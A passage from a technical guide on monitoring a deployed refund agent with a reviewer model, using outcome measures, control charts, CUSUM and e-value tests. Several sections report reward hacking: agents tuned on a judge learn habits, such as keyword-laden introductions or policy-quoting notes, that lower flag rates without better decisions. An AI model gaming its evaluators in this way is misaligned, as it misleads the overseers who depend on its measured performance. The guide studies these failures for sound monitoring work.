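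Fiedler then measured the judges' sensitivity and specificity on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. The corrected estimates wrongly put Gemma behind Qwen, by 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3) with Mistral Large as judge and by 21.8 points with Gemma 4 31B as judge. The raw verdicts also favoured Qwen, but only by 12.7 and 11.5 points, so the correction increased the error.

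The cause was a difference in specificity. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Applying Qwen's 1% rate to Gemma counted nearly all of those false alarms as evidence of real errors, and dividing by a J of 0.38 magnified their effect.

Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from 63.5 points worse to 52.8 points better. PPI++ with separate labels got the direction right, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true figure. Mistral Large's J for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and Fiedler advises against trusting any estimate from a judge that poor.

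He recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. In biology, the intervals excluded zero for both judges, which was a clear warning. However, an interval that includes zero does not rule out a problem. On the mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, but shared measurements with Mistral Large still made Gemma appear 8.9 points worse when it was 0.3 points better.

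At the refund shop, this check would be too weak to reliably detect the 0.03 drop in J that reversed the shop's conclusion. With 200 labels from each version, the difference in J has a margin of error of about ±0.35, because each sample contains fewer than 20 bad decisions.

The shop should instead draw fresh random labels from each version and calculate a separate PPI++ estimate for each. With 200 labels per version, the margin of error on the difference is about ±4.2 points, so the shop would usually be unable to detect an improvement of 2 points. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points would take about 940 labels per version. At three minutes a label, labeling both versions would take 94 hours of human work.

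## Checking verdicts against real outcomes

Human labels show whether the reviewer model agrees with people who read the same record, but the model and the people can both be wrong about what happened to the customer. An outcome measure uses evidence from outside the record. For example, the refund shop probably already counts reversals, in which staff undo the agent's decision by paying a customer it refused or reclaiming a payment. However, a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad, and many outcomes arrive late or never.

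### Good decisions and good results

A decision that is sound given what the agent knew can still turn out badly, and a careless one can turn out well, so all four combinations occur:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Good decision** | The agent pays a valid claim, and the customer keeps shopping | The agent pays a convincing claim that turns out to be fraud |
| **Bad decision** | The agent refuses without checking the order, but the claim really was too late | The agent refuses a valid claim, and the customer disputes the charge with the bank |

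People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. In later experiments with gambles, students also rated the thinking more highly when the option not chosen had turned out badly. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people and found the bias again.

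The people who label decisions for the shop should therefore not see what happened afterwards, any more than the reviewer model should.

### Why totals are more informative than single cases

Suppose that within 60 days the shop reverses 40% of bad decisions and 2% of sound ones. Of an ordinary week's decisions, it then reverses 320 bad ones and 184 sound ones, or 504 in all. A single reversal is weak evidence that a decision was bad, because more than a third of reversals undo a sound decision. A decision that isn't reversed may also be bad, since the shop reverses only 320 of the 800 bad ones.

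The total still responds to the agent:

reversal rate = 2% + 38% × error rate

If the error rate rises from 8% to 12%, reversals rise from 504 to 656. A count of this size typically varies by about 22 by chance, so an increase of 152 would be hard to miss. Baron and Hershey similarly argue that a decision-maker can learn about the odds from outcomes, but only over a sequence of similar decisions.

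However, the calculation assumes that the shop's staff behave as before. If they become more generous and reverse 4% of sound decisions instead of 2%, the total rises to 688, a bigger increase than if the agent made 50% more bad decisions.

### Choosing outcome measures

Several measures are available, and each misses something:

- *Reversals* cover both refusals and payments, but they depend on how willing staff are to change a decision.
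- *Complaints* arrive sooner, but they mostly reveal wrongful refusals.
- *Repeat contacts*, where a customer writes again about the same order, can expose an agent that keeps asking for photographs. They also include people who write to say thank you.
- *Losses*, such as payments on false claims, show what bad decisions cost. A few large cases can dominate the figure, since one loss of $6,000 equals a hundred wrongly refunded $60 kettles.
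- *Reverts* are the nearest equivalent for a coding agent. Developers revert a change when they undo it after adding it to the product.

The shop needs more than one of these. An agent that paid every claim would attract almost no complaints while losses climbed.

Waiting longer doesn't reveal events that nobody reports. For example, a customer who gives up after the third request for a photograph looks the same in the complaint figures as a satisfied one.

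The shop also can't observe the results of actions the agent didn't take. If the agent pays a claim, evidence of fraud may turn up later. If it refuses the claim as fraudulent and the customer doesn't appeal, the shop doesn't find out whether the claim was genuine. To find out, it would have to investigate a random sample of refusals, perhaps by asking those customers to send their kettles back. Paying a few refused claims at random wouldn't be enough, because a payment doesn't show whether the kettle was broken.

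### Comparing weeks at the same age

Suppose 5% of the decisions an agent makes each week are eventually reversed, half of them within 14 days and the rest within 60. A chart of reversals so far would show 5.0% for a week last spring and 2.5% for a week that ended 14 days ago, so the agent would always seem to have improved recently, even though its eventual reversal rate hadn't changed.

The shop should instead compare weeks after the same amount of time has passed, for example by the share of each week's decisions that staff reversed within 14 days. That share is 2.5% in an ordinary week and 3.3% if the error rate reaches 12%. The shop should count each reversal in the week of the original decision. Otherwise, mistakes by last month's version of the agent end up in this month's figure.

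Comparing decisions at equal age works only if reversals keep arriving at the same speed. If a backlog delays appeals by a week, the share of decisions reversed within 14 days falls even though the agent is no better, and the shop may not find out until the 60-day figures come in.

### Merge and revert rates at a software company

Outcome measures for code have similar faults. Developers propose a change as a pull request, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, and active developers were opening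 about twice as many as in early 2025.

A merge was weaker evidence of quality at the end of the study than at the start, because human review before a merge had become much lighter. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The small fall in the merge rate, from 91% to 85%, therefore doesn't establish that quality barely changed.

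Other companies have also reduced human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations with AI projects, reviewers by June 2026 wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. Even with careful review, a merge depends on more than the code. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that attributes of the submitter dominated merge outcomes.

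Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If lenient review had let many more faulty changes through, developers should have reverted a larger share of merged changes. He et al. found that reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. They estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

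They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out other harms. Counts of reverts and quick fixes leave out undiscovered defects, service failures and code that has become harder to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, some faults probably take longer to find.

The revert share also falls when the number of changes grows. Suppose developers revert 2% of each month's changes one month later, and the number of changes grows by 20% a month. Each month's reverts then equal 1.7% of that month's changes. Following every month's changes for the same number of days would remove this distortion.

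### Testing whether verdicts predict reversals

If the reviewer model can tell bad decisions from sound ones, the shop should end up reversing a larger share of the decisions it flagged than of those it passed. With the reversal rates above, an ordinary week looks like this after 60 days:

| Verdict | Bad decisions | Sound decisions | Reversals | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 560 | 460 | 233 | 22.9% |
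| Passed | 240 | 8,740 | 271 | 3.0% |
| All | 800 | 9,200 | 504 | 5.0% |

The 233 reversals in the first row are 40% of the 560 bad decisions plus 2% of the 460 sound ones. A reviewer that couldn't tell bad decisions from sound ones would have a reversal rate of about 5.0% in both the flagged and unflagged groups, and a perfect reviewer would have rates of 40% and 2%. The shop reverses fewer than half of all bad decisions, so a 22.9% reversal rate among flagged decisions doesn't mean that the other 77% of flags were wrong.

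Counting correct predictions of reversals would again favour a reviewer that passed everything. It would be right 95.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the shop's reviewer. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes the same problem in tools that predict which of two web page designs will sell more. In catalogues of past tests, the new design usually wins, so a model that always picks it is right about 75% to 85% of the time but gives no help in choosing.

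The test also fails if the verdicts influence the reversals. If staff read the flags and correct every bad decision they find, the reversal rate among flagged decisions rises to 56%, partly because staff checked those decisions. The shop can avoid this by having the reviewer judge stored records from a 60-day-old week in which no reviewer had flagged any decisions.

Even a clean test favours reviewers that catch the errors people report. Suppose there are 800 bad decisions, of which 400 are wrongful refusals and 400 are wrongful payments. The shop reverses 80% of the wrongful refusals and none of the wrongful payments. Two reviewers each catch 70% of the bad decisions and raise the same number of false alarms. The first catches 380 refusals and 180 payments, and the shop reverses 31% of the decisions this reviewer flags. The second catches 180 refusals and 380 payments, and the shop reverses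 15% of the decisions this reviewer flags.

### When verdicts and outcomes move apart

If nothing but the agent changes, the two measures should move together by predictable amounts. Each percentage point of error adds 0.65 points to the flag rate and 0.38 points to the reversal rate. If the error rate fell from 8% to 4%, the flag rate should fall from 10.2% to 7.6% and the 60-day reversal rate from 5.0% to 3.5%. Other combinations suggest different causes:

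| Flag rate | Reversal rate | Likely explanation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The agent improved | The cases became easier |
| Rises | Rises | The agent got worse | The cases became harder |
| Falls | Flat or rising | The reviewer misses more errors | The agent makes fewer errors of a kind nobody reports |
| Rises | Flat | The reviewer became harsher | The agent makes more errors of a kind nobody reports |
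| Flat | Rises | The agent makes new errors that the reviewer misses | Staff reverse more sound decisions |
| Flat | Falls | Fewer customers appeal, or staff reverse less | The agent makes fewer errors of a kind the reviewer misses |

These patterns don't prove a cause, but they show where to look first. If both measures stay flat, the agent may be stable, or two changes may have cancelled out.

### Tuning an agent on its reviewer

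When verdicts improve but outcomes don't, the main reason is that the team has tuned the agent on those verdicts. The team might have tried several prompts and kept the one with the fewest flags, or trained the agent's model with the verdicts as a reward. Both methods select whatever lowers the flag rate, whether that is better decisions or habits that make bad decisions harder for the reviewer to recognise.

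Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent end every case with a note quoting the policy. The agent still gets 8% of decisions wrong, but the reviewer now flags only 30% of the bad ones and 2% of the sound ones. The flag rate falls from 10.2% to 4.2%, while the reversal rate stays at 5.0%. Among flagged decisions, the reversal rate is 23.5%, almost the same as before, so anyone who checks only those will see little wrong. The problem shows up in the decisions the reviewer passed, where reversals rise from 271 to 404 a week.

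Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in model training. A reward model is a model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human labels were expensive, a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for a small reward model's score. That score kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the one that scored highest, the large model's score followed this formula:

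gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is largest when *d* is α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. A moderate amount of tuning on a reviewer can therefore improve the answers, even if further tuning reverses the gain. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods that don't use a reward model.

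Newer judges still have this problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on scores from judges that scored without reasoning first. Most of the models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their scores from a separate, stronger judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

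Tuning a prompt can have a similar effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that check contracts and an optimiser that automatically rewrites their prompts. One judge compared an agent's explanations with human reviewers' explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser made the agent add a standard introduction full of those keywords to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

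In another of Wahi's examples, a software bug had labelled a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant. The judge therefore counted the agent's correct objection as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. These are one engineer's field observations, and most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases.

Wahi keeps some cases out of tuning to detect prompts that work only on the examples used to write them. This helps, but it can easily miss a trick like the keyword introduction if the same judge scores the held-out cases.

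### A second reviewer that nobody tunes on

A second reviewer model that isn't used in tuning can help show whether an improvement is real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge scoring each answer against a checklist. Three stronger models from different families scored the same answers, but their scores were not used in training.

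When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the checklist credit that the judge had newly awarded, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The second reviewer should also have different criteria. The panel preferred the model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the checklist's weight was for including something, so adding material raised the score. A second reviewer that used the refund shop's existing criteria could miss the same faults as the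 first.

The two reviewers can have different flag rates. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 training steps and looks for diverging scores, which a fixed bias in either judge can't cause. Suppose the shop's first reviewer normally flags 10.2% of decisions and the second flags 14%. If tuning cuts the first reviewer's rate to 4.2% and the second's stays at 14%, the agent has probably adapted to the first reviewer. Having the second reviewer read 1,000 random decisions a week would cost $20 at the price assumed earlier and measure its flag rate to within about two percentage points.

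A second reviewer sometimes confirms a gain measured by the first. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a research agent's prompt, then had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different family than the original judges, rescore 12 tasks. The gain was 0.129 by Opus's scores, compared with 0.069 by the original judges' scores. Opus's verdicts also matched one author's labels on 48 test items at least as often as the original judges' verdicts did. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), prompts tuned with Llama 3.3 as judge still scored higher than a rival method's prompts when judges from other families scored the same outputs.

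The judge used to tune prompts may affect how well the gains carry over to other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) compared one strict and one lenient judge on legal questions. Prompts tuned on the lenient judge did better with the strict judge than prompts tuned on the strict judge did with the lenient one.

A second reviewer can also give undeserved high scores. Liu and colleagues found that some of their trained models also received high scores from a judge not used in the training. If the team regularly uses the second reviewer's flags to choose prompts, it is tuning on that reviewer too. The shop should save the second reviewer for versions it is nearly ready to release, and still check the 60-day reversals afterwards.

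## Detecting a rise or fall in decision quality

Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from 8% to 12% one Monday and stays there. The shop has three weekly figures that could show the rise: the reviewer model's flag rate, the PPI++ estimate of the error rate from that week's 200 human labels, and the share of decisions that staff reverse within 14 days. All three vary even when the agent hasn't changed, so the shop needs a rule for telling a real change from chance.

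### How soon each measure shows the change

| Measure | Ordinary week | After the change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 10.2% | 12.8% | 0.3 points |
| Estimated error rate | 8% | 12% | 1.6 points |
| Reversals within 14 days | 2.5% | 3.3% | 0.16 points |

The flag rate rises by 2.6 points, more than eight times its standard error, so the change is obvious at the end of the first week.

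The estimated error rate rises by 4 points, which is 2.5 times the standard error of one week's estimate. The estimate for the week before the change is just as uncertain, so the difference between the two weeks has a standard error of about 2.4 points. An ordinary test at the 5% level would detect the rise only about 40% of the time. With three weeks of labels on each side of the change, it would detect the rise a little over 80% of the time.

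Reversals rise by nearly five standard errors, but the shop has to wait 14 days for them, so they show the change about three weeks after it began.

The slower measures are still useful because a jump in the flag rate could come from a change in the reviewer rather than in the agent's decisions. A practical approach is to investigate when the flag rate jumps and use the two slower measures to check whether decision quality has changed.

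The standard error of 0.3 points assumes that decisions are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that interactions with a deployed model are usually dependent, because users adapt to earlier replies and many answers draw on the same tools and documents. One faulty batch of kettles, for example, could bring the shop hundreds of nearly identical claims. If cases came in groups of ten that always got the same verdict, the flag rate would vary by about 1 point from week to week instead of 0.3. The shop should therefore measure how much its flag rate has varied in past weeks rather than rely on the formula alone.

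### The cost of looking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, which is acceptable for a single test. But if the shop runs an independent test every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%, and it should expect two or three. After investigating two false alarms, people will probably start to ignore the alarms.

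Testing more often causes more false alarms, even when the tests share most of their data. Li re-ran a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation and got false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a simpler demonstration in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They calculated a lower limit for an average, designed to exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The limit stayed within that rate when they checked each sequence of data once. When they recalculated it as each sequence grew to 1,000 observations, the share of sequences in which it had been too high at least once soon passed 10%.

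The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk among the tests. For 52 tests and a 5% risk over the year, each test gets about 0.1%. A jump of 2.6 points in the flag rate is still far beyond the stricter limit, but changes in the estimated error rate become harder to detect. Even if the shop knew the 8% baseline exactly, the estimate would have to reach about 13% to set off an alarm, and an agent with a true error rate of 12% would set one off in only about one week in three. Podkopaev and Ramdas found a similar loss of power, which they attribute to the correction treating overlapping tests as unrelated.

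### Control charts

The charts factories use to monitor production can also detect changes in an agent's decision quality. According to Xie, all such methods calculate a statistic after each observation and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but delays the detection of a real change.

The simplest version, the Shewhart control chart, plots each week's figure between two limits:

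limits = baseline ± 3 × standard error

For the flag rate, the limits are 9.3% and 11.1%, so a week at 12.8% sets off an alarm. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the average time between false alarms as 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm at each point. For these limits, that average is about 370 points, so with weekly checks the shop would get a false alarm about once every seven years.

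A daily chart reacts faster. A day has about 1,430 decisions, so the standard error is 0.8 points and the upper limit is 12.6%. If the flag rate rises to 12.8%, a day's figure crosses that limit about 59% of the time, and the alarm comes after 1.7 days on average. However, a daily chart gives one false alarm a year instead of one every seven years. It also has to allow for differences between days of the week. *Continuous Production Eval*, an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a judge score that is normally 4.3 on Tuesdays and 3.8 on Sundays, so 3.9 would be a problem on a Tuesday but not on a Sunday.

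The same post recommends a baseline from the last seven days, updated as traffic changes. This could hide a slow decline. Suppose the agent's error rate rises by half a point a week for eight weeks. The flag rate rises by about 0.3 points each week, so no week looks unusual next to the previous one, although the total rise is again 2.6 points. A fixed baseline would expose the decline, but Xie cites work on control charts for groups of agents that learn or face changing inputs, where a fixed baseline may no longer describe normal behaviour. A reasonable compromise is to reset a fixed baseline only after a known change, such as a new version of the agent, using fresh human labels to establish what is now normal.

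The plain chart is also slow to detect small changes, because it uses only one week of data at a time. If the error rate rises from 8% to 9%, the average flag rate rises to about 10.9%, which is still inside the limits. Random variation puts the weekly rate above the upper limit in about one week in five, so the alarm takes five weeks on average. A rise to 8.5% takes about 35 weeks to detect.

### Weighted averages and cumulative sums

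Combining scores from several weeks makes small changes easier to see. *Agent Capsules* (2026) describes software that runs groups of agents and uses a simple version of this method. A judge model scores the output, and the software uses the average score from the last ten runs to decide whether to undo a change to how the agents work. The judge's scores vary even when it rates the same output repeatedly, so acting on single scores would cause needless reversals.

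An exponentially weighted moving average gives recent weeks more weight without dropping older ones completely:

new average = w × this week's flag rate + (1 − w) × old average

With *w* at 0.2, this week counts for 20%, last week for 16%, the week before for 12.8%, and so on. The average varies a third as much as the weekly figures, so the three-standard-error limits narrow to 10.2% ± 0.3 points. If the agent's error rate rises to 9% and the flag rate stays at 10.85%, the average rises to 10.33%, 10.43% and then 10.52%, which sets off an alarm in the third week.

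The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the amounts by which the figures exceed the baseline. Xie traces this line of work to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. The formula is

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + flag rate − baseline − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the sum passes a threshold. The allowance is an amount that the shop subtracts every week so that small random excesses don't accumulate. A common choice is half the change that the shop wants to detect. For a jump of 2.6 points, the allowance is 1.3. With a baseline of 10.2 and a threshold of 1.5, the sum develops like this:

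| Week | Flag rate | Flag rate − 10.2 − 1.3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.4% | −1.1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 9.9% | −1.6 | 0 |
| First week after the change | 12.8% | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second week after the change | 12.8% | +1.3 | 2.6, alarm |

The CUSUM raises the alarm in the second week, a week later than the plain control chart. These settings would be needlessly cautious if the flag rate varied by only 0.3 points. They make more sense if it varies by 1 point, as it would with cases in groups of ten. The plain chart would then have an upper limit of 13.2% and would take about three weeks on average to detect the jump to 12.8%. The CUSUM would take slightly less than two weeks, with a false alarm about once in five years.

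The settings also determine which changes the CUSUM can detect. A rise in the error rate from 8% to 9% raises the weekly flag rate by 0.65 points. An allowance of 1.3 subtracts more than that each week, so the sum mostly stays at zero. A shop that wants to detect small, lasting changes needs a smaller allowance. If the flag rate varies by 0.3 points, an allowance of 0.16 with the same threshold detects the rise to 8.5% in about ten weeks, compared with 35 weeks for the plain chart.

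SAS, a statistics software company, describes choosing the settings by average run length, which is the average number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change of the size that matters. JMP, another statistics package, offers a "head start", in which the sum begins above zero, and this is useful after a repair. Suppose the shop rolls back a faulty prompt and restarts the sum at 0.75. If the flag rate is still 12.8%, the sum reaches 2.05 and the alarm goes off after one week instead of two. If the repair worked, the sum falls back to zero.

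The method can also work on a much shorter timescale. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM alarms to detect during a single run that an agent is going wrong.

### Tests that stay valid however often the shop looks

The run lengths above depend on knowing how the figure behaves in normal weeks. Some newer tests don't need this knowledge and also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if someone checks after every label.

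One method uses a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value when the data are checked once, at a planned time. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, recalculated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Each interval must therefore be wider than an ordinary one.

Podkopaev and Ramdas base an alarm on such sequences. The monitoring team decides how large a rise in the error rate it will tolerate. The alarm goes off when the lower limit for the current error rate exceeds the upper limit for the baseline error rate plus the tolerated rise. If the true rise never exceeds the tolerance, the chance of ever getting an alarm stays below a level the team sets. The labels can arrive late or in batches, so the method suits a team that labels 200 decisions at the end of the week.

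Their test responds to errors, not to unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model to read handwritten digits, then gave it altered images and tolerated a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Of the three alterations, only moving and distorting the digit was consistently harmful, although it looks the mildest to a person. Similarly, a sudden wave of garden furniture claims in the refund log would be unusual, but it shouldn't set off the alarm unless the agent makes more mistakes.

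Another kind of test uses e-values, which are easiest to understand as the winnings of a gambler. The gambler starts with $1 and bets, before seeing each human label, that the agent's error rate is above a limit. If the error rate is at or below the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. A team that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false one. The version that Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, use to monitor a deployed model multiplies one term for each decision:

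E = product of [1 + b × (x − limit)]

Here *x* is 1 for a bad decision and 0 for a sound one, and *b* is the size of the bet. The bet may change, but its size can depend only on earlier labels. If the limit is 10% and *b* is 0.22, each bad decision multiplies the winnings by about 1.2 and each sound one by about 0.98. If exactly 10% of decisions are bad, the average multiplier is 1.

Tolerating a larger rise makes the test slower. If the refund agent's error rate is 12% from the first label on, the test needs roughly these numbers of labels to reach 20:

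| Limit | Labels | Weeks at 200 labels a week |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 310 | 1.6 |
| 9% | 600 | 3 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 7 |

These figures assume the best possible bet for an error rate of 12%, so a real test would take longer. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) similarly finds that the expected delay of its method shrinks as the gap between the old and new error rates grows.

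The agent's past good performance can make the delay much longer. With a limit of 10% and the same bets, an agent at 8% reduces the gambler's winnings by about 70% a week. After ten weeks at 8%, the gambler has almost nothing left, and a rise to 12% then takes about 36 weeks to set off the alarm instead of seven.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which the shop starts a new test at regular intervals, keeps the old ones running and raises the alarm when any of them does. CUSUM avoids the problem in a similar way, since its sum never falls below zero. But starting new tests weakens the guarantee, because the shop can then limit only how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one. With a new 5% test every week, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 weeks. Raising the threshold from 20 to 100 increases that minimum to 100 weeks, but with a 9% limit it also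 lengthens the delay from three weeks to between four and five.

### Using the reviewer's verdicts to get an earlier alarm

The tests described so far use only human labels. Csillag and colleagues combine e-values with prediction-powered inference so the test can also use unlabelled cases. They tried this on a model that predicts forest type from map data, with true labels for about 0.5% of cases. A second model predicted whether the first had made a mistake, which is similar to what a reviewer model does.

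Csillag and colleagues gradually corrupted the labels to imitate a decline. The combined method raised the alarm far sooner than a test that used only the labelled cases. A test that used the second model's predictions without correcting them was even faster, but it raised the alarm before the error rate had passed the limit. A refund shop that ran the uncorrected test on its reviewer's flags would risk the same kind of false alarm.

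At the shop, 200 labels combined with the reviewer model's verdicts are about as informative as 300 labels alone, so using the verdicts could shorten the delays in the table by about a third at best.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar combination on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They used the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas but estimated the error rate from one labelled and 15 unlabelled items at each step. The model answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 on they gave it harder questions that a larger model had also got wrong.

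The true average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm about 220 steps later, at about step 500. The method that used labels alone took about 250 steps, until about step 530, so the combined method's delay was 12% shorter.

The alarm came earlier with a stronger labelling model, on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These figures are for a version that adjusts how much it relies on the labelling model as labels arrive. With a fixed setting, the alarms came 11 to 21 steps later.

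A poor labelling model can delay the alarm compared with using labels alone. The correction adds and subtracts predictions, so the estimate for a single step can fall below 0% or above 100%, and the test has to widen its limits to allow for this. The predictions help only if they reduce random variation enough to make up for the wider limits. Relying only on unlabelled data is also risky. In a test on images, a method that did this never raised the alarm, although the limit had been passed.

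Zhang and colleagues allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, so their results are probably better than a cautious team would get in practice. With a 5% risk, all the alarms would come later.

Their method also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which makes it slow to detect a recent change. In the test, the questions got harder at step 200, but the average didn't pass the limit until step 280. The delay grows with the length of the period before the decline. Suppose the refund agent has an error rate of 8% for 50 weeks, then 12%, and the limit is 9%. The average doesn't reach 9% until almost 17 weeks after the change, and no test of that average could properly raise the alarm sooner. Restarting the average with each new version of the agent would help only if a new version caused the decline.

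Zhang and colleagues tested the method on question answering, where the labelling model only has to supply its own answer for comparison. Nobody has yet shown how much time it would save on the different task of judging a refund from a long log.

### Claims of improvement

A claim that the agent has improved needs the same evidence as a claim that it has got worse. Teams may be less strict about apparent improvements, since nobody has to investigate them.

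A common mistake is to act after a bad week and credit the action for the recovery. Suppose the agent's error rate is always 8% and the shop changes the prompt whenever the weekly estimate is above 10%. Chance alone will produce about five such weeks a year, with an average estimate of 10.7%. The next week's estimate will average 8%, so even a useless change will appear to cut the error rate by an average of 2.7 points. This effect is called regression to the mean. To keep it from distorting the comparison, the shop should exclude the week that triggered the change and use earlier weeks as the baseline.

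Another mistake is to check the results after every batch of labels and announce an improvement the first time the test is positive. This is also repeated testing, and the same methods solve it. A CUSUM for improvements adds up how far the flag rate falls below the baseline. An e-value test can check for an error rate below 8% instead of above it. If a new prompt cuts the error rate to 6%, the e-value test needs about 1,000 labels, or five weeks of labelling, to confirm the improvement. The flag rate would show a change sooner, but it can't confirm on its own that the agent improved.

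### Fixing the rule beforehand

Someone who chooses the threshold after seeing the figures can make almost any week look normal or alarming. The shop should therefore decide, before monitoring starts, how large a change in decision quality it will tolerate and how many false alarms it will accept.

A team can set the tolerated change by comparing the cost of bad decisions with the cost of an investigation. Suppose a bad decision costs the shop $25 on average. Each additional percentage point of error means 100 more bad decisions a week, which cost $2,500. If an investigation costs $5,000, a lasting rise of one point costs as much as an investigation within two weeks, so one point is a sensible tolerance and the limit is 9%.

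The shop gets more false alarms as it watches more charts. One weekly chart with limits at three standard errors gives a false alarm about every seven years. With 20 such charts, perhaps for different products and types of claim, the shop gets one about every 18 weeks. Widening the limits to 3.3 standard errors reduces that to about one a year across all 20.

With both numbers fixed, the shop can work out the delay and decide whether it is acceptable. In the e-value test with a 9% limit, a rise to 12% takes about three weeks to detect, during which the agent makes 1,200 extra bad decisions. Labelling 400 decisions a week instead of 200 would halve both the delay and the number of extra bad decisions, but would take ten more hours of human work a week. If such a decline happens once a year, the extra labelling takes 520 hours a year and avoids 600 bad decisions. At $25 each, that saves $15,000,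 or about $29 per hour of extra labelling.

The shop also needs a baseline. The tianpan.co post recommends running a new system for seven to 14 days before turning on alarms. That is long enough to cover differences between weekdays, but it gives a weekly chart only one or two data points, too few to show how much normal weeks vary. The shop can get more by having the current reviewer judge several months of stored decisions. It can then run the proposed rule over those weeks to see how often the alarm would have gone off. It can also add 2.6 points to the flag rate from a randomly chosen week onwards to see how long the rule would take to detect the change.

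## Finding out whether the agent, its work or the reviewer changed

One Monday, the refund shop's flag rate is 11.2%, just above the control chart's upper limit of 11.1%, which sets off the alarm. The agent may have got worse, customers may have sent harder cases, or the reviewer model may be judging differently. Several of these can happen at once, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others.

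### Adjusting for a change in the work

The shop handles routine refunds and disputed ones, and the agent makes more mistakes on the disputed ones. Suppose the mix has shifted:

| | Routine | Disputed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week: share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Ordinary week: error rate | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Alarm week: share of cases | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Alarm week: error rate | 4% | 18% | 9.6% |

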